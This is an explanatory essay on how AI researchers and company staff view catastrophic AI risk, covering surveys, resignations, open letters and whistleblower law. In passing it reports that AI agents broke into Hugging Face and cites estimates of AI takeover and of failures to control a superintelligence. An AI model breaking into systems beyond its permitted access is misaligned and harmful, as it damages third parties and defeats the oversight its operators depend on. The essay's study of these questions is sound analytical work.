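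When Grace and colleagues listed eleven possible harms, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

The median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent in all three rounds, whereas it should have risen if large numbers of researchers had been coming round to the warnings. The share giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out and hundreds of prominent people had signed the statement on extinction in the meantime. Respondents did come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, moving the date for even odds from 2060 to 2047, but they do not seem to have concluded that it was more dangerous.

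Small changes in these figures mean little, because the surveys are not perfectly comparable. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted only NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals, though authors from the original two answered much like everyone else. Only 73 per cent of respondents finished the 2022 survey, against 95 per cent in 2023, so dropouts could have affected the 2022 result more. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the same question in 2019, and the median answer for the worst outcome was 2 per cent (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

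Opinion about safety research changed more. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. In 2023, a majority also rated Stuart Russell's main worry, that an advanced system gives people what they ask for rather than what they want, as a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

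Persuasion could explain this shift, but the field's membership had also changed. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, according to an earlier version of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). About half of the respondents had therefore not yet started in their area in 2016, so newcomers could account for much of the shift even if no individual changed their mind.

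### How wording moves the answer

Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. Some gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The median answer was 5 per cent for the broader question and 10 per cent for the one about control. The question about control should have drawn lower answers, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to extinction.

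The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Among those who answered about control, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of those who answered the broader question. That four-point difference was enough to move the median from one round number to the next, and with 661 people in one group and 1,321 in the other, it could be due to chance. Even so, the answers about control should logically have been lower, and there is no sign that they were.

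Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Answers also depended on whether respondents gave a year for a set probability or a probability for a set year. The forecast time until a 50% chance for all tasks was 17 years with one method and 34 with the other.

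### What researchers thought worried people had misunderstood

The 2016 survey asked how much people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research, and what they misunderstood. Grace (2017) sorted 74 written answers into groups and thought that three of the groups expressed essentially the same view. In this view, AI looked impressive in a few examples, but those examples were much of what it could do. It needed very well-specified problems and often failed after slight changes to them. Nobody knew how to build a general system, and building even one that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. Other respondents objected to the idea of AI ruling over people or fighting them, or to fears about unemployment.

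This persuaded Grace that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. She also suspected that the respondents had misunderstood the people they were criticising. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so when they meet someone who is worried, they think that person expects dangerous AI soon. Scott Alexander had likewise concluded in 2015 that the two sides differed mainly over when to start preparing.

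Most of the 118 people who answered the multiple-choice version thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. In 2023, 55 per cent of respondents still thought so, although the survey's median estimate for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5 per cent. These results can be consistent, because "people's concerns" covers films about killer robots as well as Bostrom's book. But the main complaint in 2016 was that the AI of the time needed every problem spelled out. That no longer holds, since hundreds of AI programs have worked together to break into Hugging Face.

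### Industry and academia compared

The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to opinion in universities than in companies. In 2023 Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied, and found that industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the others. Polls of academics alone also show hope mixed with some alarm. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 per cent were pessimistic.

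Severin Field compared the two groups directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They described themselves as academic researchers, industry engineers or researchers, AI safety researchers, or something else, and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

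The safety researchers answered differently from the other two groups. On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, they averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry respondents 3.6. On the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.3, 2.9 and 2.7. Industry respondents were therefore about as sceptical of AI risk as academics, which is surprising given what the heads of AI companies say. Industry respondents were also the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time.

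These averages come from very few people. They are consistent with groups of 55 academics, 14 industry respondents and 7 safety researchers. If one industry engineer had answered 5 instead of 1, the industry average would have moved by almost 0.3, which is about the size of the gap between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated. The gap between the safety researchers and the rest is hard to explain by chance, but most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. An "industry engineer" could work at any firm that uses machine learning, so the group may include nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

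In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a mild statement. Since 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think that engineers should consider catastrophic risks and also that newspapers exaggerate them.

### Familiarity and concern

Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same aims, such as survival, tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. That correlation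 was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Altman had used the idea in his 2015 blog post. If Field is right, people become worried by learning the arguments and finding them persuasive.

Selection would produce the same link. People who are already worried read about AI safety, and some take jobs in it, where they pick up the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey reaches 100 people. Ten are safety researchers, who all know a term and are all worried. Of the other 90, 30 know the term, and 40 per cent are worried, both among those who know it and among those who don't. Then 22 of the 40 people who know the term are worried, or 55 per cent, against 40 per cent of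 those who don't know it. Knowledge and worry would be linked in the survey even though learning the term had not changed anyone's mind.

Separating the two explanations requires giving people the arguments and seeing whether their opinions change. Field tried this on a small scale. Respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages were by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance.

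This is evidence against the idea that a good essay converts engineers on the spot, but it is weaker evidence about slower persuasion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the test would have missed anything but a large effect. Participants also spent only five minutes with an excerpt, while Jaan Tallinn read for most of a year before he emailed Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky took about eight years to make AI a priority.

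### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In October 2026 Anthropic published a much larger survey of staff at a frontier company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, but only 5 per cent of US workers expected this of their own jobs. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were surveyed in August, and the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do.

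These findings measure how capable people expect AI to become, not whether they think it will be dangerous. Someone who looks forward to a machine that wins Nobel prizes may not fear it, so the 91 per cent is not a count of worried employees. Expecting powerful AI soon is only one part of concern about AI risk, though it was a large part of Shane Legg's.

The survey also cannot explain why the staff expect so much. Sacher and colleagues point to their experience of using AI. Among people who use it at work, 59 per cent of staff say that it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 per cent of other US adults. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and staff may own shares that will be worth more if they are right. Surveying recruits in their first week and again a year later would help to separate these explanations.

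Other surveys comparing experts with the public suggest that people who work on AI are not usually alarmed about it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the American public was increasingly apprehensive and that experts were far more optimistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds wide gaps between experts and the public on jobs, the economy and health care.

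### Who answered, and who did not

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts, Zhang and Field contacted did not reply.

| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%) | Median of 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | Median of 5%; 48% of respondents gave at least 10% |
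| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | Median of 5%; 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Field, 2025 | Mainly NeurIPS authors, with doctoral students and safety fellows | 111 (about 10%) | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Sacher and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic staff and US adults | 1,334 and 10,980 | 91% and 39% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |

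Low response rates matter if worried people are more likely to reply. In 2023, 15 of every 100 people replied and 38 per cent of those gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, so about 6 of the 100 certainly held that view. The true share could be anything from 6 per cent, if nobody else held it, to 91 per cent, if everyone else did. More realistically, if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, 38 worried respondents for every 62 others would mean 19 for every 62 in the whole field. That would be about 23 per cent of the field, which is well below 38 per cent but still far too many to call a fringe.

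AI Impacts took sensible precautions against selection bias by paying respondents $50 and telling them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Few enthusiasts seem to have taken part, since only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Bostrom and Vincent Müller took less care in the letter they sent to highly cited professors for an earlier survey, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints. The letter gave the title and subtitle of Bostrom's forthcoming book and asked professors to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", though those who did think so had little reason to reply.

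The AI Impacts sample may not be representative. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster, so the figures would be too high if such people were more likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than others to take part, although seniority made little difference to the answers. Critics have also complained that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. Grace replied that AI Impacts had randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, and that about 95 per cent of respondents in 2023 had answered one of them. That answers the complaint for 2023, but in 2022 the two versions then in use received only 149 and 162 answers.

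Field's sample is more exposed to self-selection. Field invited safety fellows and about 20 LinkedIn contacts directly, and acknowledged that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. A few hundred answers from named companies would be more useful for comparing industry with academia than another few thousand from conference authors.

### Probabilities without a model

Even with a perfect sample, it would be unclear what respondents meant by a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes, and respondents had no past cases on which to base an estimate. Some may have worked out the figure, while others may have written 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

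A model would break the estimate into steps. Someone might give a 50 per cent chance that companies build systems with goals of their own, a 40 per cent chance that those goals are then harmful, and a 25 per cent chance that people then fail to stop them. Multiplied together, these also come to 5 per cent, but a critic can argue with each step, and an event such as the Hugging Face break-in can change the estimate for one of them. Models can disagree too. Grace and colleagues cite formal models of when human-level AI will arrive, with median dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

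When many guesses are averaged, independent errors tend to cancel out, but errors that everyone shares, such as a common reaction to the question's wording, do not. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. They gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of other rare events. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions, though neither group has a record on questions like this one.

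AI researchers' forecasts about their own field have not been very reliable. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years, as Live Science reported in September 2026. An estimate of extinction risk depends both on what AI can do and on whether a society could contain a system that had gone wrong, and researchers know far less about the second.

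## Resignations and open letters by AI company staff

Resigning from an AI company can mean losing a salary, valuable shares and the goodwill of future employers. This makes it much harder to explain by self-interest than answering the AI Impacts survey, which took a researcher about 15 minutes. But some people who left gave up less because they were near retirement or soon joined a rival, and signing an open letter carries almost no risk if the chief executive has signed it too.

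### Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

Hinton left Google in May 2023 at 75, after ten years there. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think general AI was decades away but no longer did. He has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

In interviews that spring, Hinton attributed the change partly to a difference between computers and brains. A thousand copies of one neural network can each study something different and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections, which is far faster than people explaining things to one another in words. He had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains, and he now suspected that computers already had the better method.

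Hinton is one of the best examples of an insider who was persuaded, because he said publicly what he used to think and what had changed his mind, and no accident played a part. His departure from Google adds less to the evidence than his change of mind, because he was not giving up a career in protest. He also said that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and he praised Google for acting responsibly.

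On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and three chief executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement asked nothing of their companies. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the three executives signed that letter, though they may have had good reasons to think a pause unwise.

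Time reported that nobody from Meta had signed the extinction statement. Some people feared that the statement would distract from bias and misinformation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told them that societies could manage several risks at once and that ignoring present harms would be reckless.

### OpenAI's leavers in 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company then dissolved. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew what resources the team got, so his complaint deserves more weight than a general warning about the future. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work, which suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building AI rather than to anyone building it.

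Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger personal risk when he left OpenAI's governance staff that April. "I lost hope that they would act responsibly," he said in a statement that The Spokesman-Review printed. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed in May that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade even mentioning its existence. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

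Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. He could not have known that when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said. But he had worked on AI risk at research groups before he joined OpenAI, so his case supports the view that people already concerned about AI risk joined AI companies. It does not show that anything at OpenAI first persuaded him.

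The agreements also make it harder to know why people who left earlier stayed silent. They may have had no complaints, or they may have promised not to voice any and not to disclose that promise.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers from AI were still legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

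- to make no agreement that stops staff from criticising the company over risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss the risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, evidently because they thought signing could hurt them. That risk makes this short list better evidence of conviction than a longer list on a letter that employers approve of.

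### The departures of February 2026

Several people left AI companies in the same week of February 2026, for quite different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his published resignation letter, "The world is in peril". Lichtenberg counts his exit among those motivated by safety, but according to Gizmodo, Sharma meant "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just AI or bioweapons, and a footnote referred readers to a philosophy book on a "meta-crisis". Sharma also wrote that he had seen how hard it was, at Anthropic and in himself, to let values govern actions. He did not describe or predict an AI accident.

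Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's tests of advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she objected that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. That harm would come from a business decision, with the system working as intended. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, also left that week and did not publicly complain about safety. Of these four departures, only Sharma's relates to AI accidents, and only loosely.

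### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no way to slow down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

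The signatories had asked for the means to slow automated AI development later if necessary, but many news reports described this as a demand for an immediate slowdown. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN, made that mistake in its headline and opening sentence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request correctly and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

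Some signatories wanted more than the text asked for. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. As with the 2015 open letter, people with rather different views were able to sign the same text.

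The request makes sense as a way out of what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 points each instead of 3. An agreement to slow down fixes this only if each company can check that the other is complying. The tools might therefore include a way for inspectors to measure how much computing power a company uses for AI research. Some of the experts Nolan cites had something like nuclear arms control in mind.

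The list grew quickly. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub called akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the evening of 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. The site soon showed 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August. The first evening's copy gives the clearest breakdown by company:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Senior signatories |
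|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
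| Others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

Nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI. They may still have been a minority there. In August 1,334 employees answered a company survey, so the 533 who signed were at most about 40 per cent of the staff. The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, whose signatures are weak evidence of what engineers think. The change at Meta is more striking, because none of its employees had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but three years later its AI division's chief scientist was near the top of the list.

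Signing carried little risk for most people. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down. By the time 1,224 people had signed, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request also suited the companies, because any slowdown would come later and bind their competitors too, so even an executive who never intended to slow down could have signed without embarrassment.

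Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Some people in the industry apparently still thought it unwise to express even this much concern in public, although their chief executive or chief scientist had just done so.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed, resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he wrote that he had done pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

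Coxon criticized each employer for a different reason. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. OpenAI's founders had used the same race argument against Google. Coxon called acting on it a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business taking on everyone's behalf. He argued that anyone trying to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.

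Coxon was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought it might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would go well beyond the statement he had signed in July.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have been worth a good deal to him. He also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because he still owned shares in OpenAI and a ban on improving models would presumably reduce their value. The Next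 Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry, whereas Leike had moved to a competitor.

All this makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as insincere, but he had limited knowledge of Anthropic. He told Axios he had been there for four months, though *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair, says that some reports give a shorter time. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He expected that it would, because he believed a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had revealed no hidden wrongdoing. He objected to a strategy that Anthropic had always described openly.

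He did claim to reveal what insiders thought. He wrote that executives and senior researchers phrased things in the press "to sound sensible" and expressed fear in private. If so, insiders' public statements understate their worry, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the worry were mainly a sales pitch. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but two of his senior colleagues soon supported him in public.

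### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

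Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, explained the position at more length, in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". They carried on because of commercial incentives and because they thought other developers would be less careful. According to Marks, researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but could not reliably align them. He described the plan, so far as there was one, as making AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He also wrote that many staff desperately wanted to slow down, and that this was the intent of "Pacing the Frontier". The July headlines therefore seem more accurate about what the signatories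 wanted than about what they requested.

Hubinger's estimate is a judgment, with no published model behind it. It is not extraordinary for the field, since 38 per cent of the machine-learning authors in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, though Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. His remark about the missing plan may be the more useful evidence, because he is in charge of much of the work. According to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), sceptics suspect that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's remark fits poorly with that suspicion. Saying that a product could kill everyone may advertise its power, but saying, weeks before a share sale, that the company does not know how to control what it is building is hard to explain as an attempt to attract investors.

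On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei's agreement suggests that Hubinger and Marks had not risked their jobs by speaking, but it committed his company to little.

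By 13 September, 169 million people or accounts had seen Coxon's first post, about 28 times as many as had seen Leike's in 2024. paddo thinks it spread because colleagues confirmed it. Lichtenberg points to the public's growing hostility to data centres, which had prepared people to think badly of AI companies, and to repetition, which can make a belief seem more plausible. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on his site Interconnects that "fear sells". Coxon's supporters had also planned the release to some extent, since *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. None of this counts for or against his argument, because a false warning can spread in the same way as a true one.

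A person's willingness to resign does not make their forecast accurate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon ended with an appeal to other researchers, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Someone who leaves can speak without an employer's permission and stops contributing to work they think is dangerous. If enough skilled people left together, a company would have to listen, because it could not easily replace them all.

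Marks said he stayed because he hoped his research would reduce the chance of extinction, which is the usual reason people give. Safety researchers inside a frontier company can study its newest models and argue against a release before it happens. They can also confirm or deny what a departing colleague says, as Marks and Hubinger did.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the three men did different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so in his view stopping reduced the danger. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose some of its alignment research but continue pretraining. A pretraining researcher who accepts Hubinger's estimate has a much weaker reason to stay than Hubinger does.

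Resignations also change who remains at a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the members who care most about an organisation's quality, and are most likely to push for improvement, are often the first to leave. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to a reckless release, and 40 of them resign. The objectors fall from 10 per cent of the staff to about 6 per cent, and the next reckless release becomes a little easier. The same thing may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when, by Kokotajlo's count, roughly half of the AGI safety staff left within a few months.

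The argument for staying is suspiciously convenient, though, because it lets people keep their salaries and shares while believing that they are doing good. It can also justify staying almost regardless of what the company does. One remedy is to decide in advance which actions by the company would be unacceptable. An Anthropic employee has written about keeping a list of such actions and being ready to quit if the company took any of them. A private list helps the person who keeps it stay honest, but nobody else can tell whether the company has done something on it.

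Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned in September 2026 to join its nonprofit board. He wrote in a personal statement on joining that he came back because he thought the company could reduce the risk significantly if it chose to. That November he told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent in *My views on "doom"* (2023), so his concern predated the incidents of 2026.

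Lichtenberg could list only about five notable exits or joint statements over safety between 2023 and September 2026, in an industry that employs many thousands of people. Most insiders stayed. Some must share Marks's reasons, some are presumably not worried, and others may be worried but unable or unwilling to give up the money, so the number of resignations does not show how many people are in each group.

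### What changed in company rules and the law

The clearest result of the 2024 departures was that OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares. That July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US securities regulator about the company's agreements with staff. They said the agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to ask the company's permission before telling federal authorities anything. OpenAI later published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns.

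California went further with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers several of the requests in the 2024 letter. Companies that train frontier models may not forbid or punish certain reports by staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

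Anthropic publicly supported the bill. The Decoder reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit it and burden smaller rivals. The whistleblower provisions fit that accusation poorly, since they mainly help staff report their own employer.

The law would have done little to protect Coxon. As a pretraining researcher, he probably fell outside the group it protects, and it covers reports to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, not posts on X. He also had only a general danger to report, which his employer already acknowledged, and not a specific one. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to protect more kinds of AI workers and to stop companies from making them waive the protection.

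Politicians responded faster to the events of 2026 than to earlier warnings. On 4 August Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed "Pacing the Frontier", and his office's *STATEMENT* (2026) called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signatories had not requested. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The resignation gave Sanders an occasion for a bill he was already working on.

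## How outside researchers received the warnings

Within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, senators were repeating his warning. By then, researchers outside the companies had been arguing about such warnings for more than ten years. Some thought the danger was too distant to study, or a distraction from harm that AI was already doing. Others suspected the warnings were marketing, and a later group expected AI to spread about as gradually as electricity did. During those years, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent professors in the field, concluded that the danger was real.

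### Too distant to worry about

In 2015 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, dismissed fears of killer machines because the popular vision "equates intelligence with autonomy" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). He argued that a program can be very clever and still do nothing until somebody asks it to. The next year he added an argument about timing and ran a poll to support it.

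AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll of AAAI fellows in March 2016. The AAAI, the professional body that had convened the sceptical panel of 2008, sent 193 of its fellows one question on Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, including Geoffrey Hinton. None expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 chose "more than 25 years" and 20 chose "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups, called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and told readers of *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

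One of the 54 was Russell, who was astonished to find himself counted as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, wrote a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. An earlier survey that Bostrom used had asked, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered it gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. Only 29 of the 100 people contacted had replied, so "more than half" may mean 15 or 16 people. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's numbers would equally have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

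Etzioni's conclusion follows only if a danger more than 25 years away can safely be ignored today, and few people reason that way about the climate. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but argued for starting early because the research and coordination would themselves take several decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research takes 30 years and that AI will probably arrive in 40 but has a one-in-five chance of arriving in 20. Waiting ten years to start would probably leave enough time, but if AI arrived in 20 years, the research would finish 20 years after it instead of 10.

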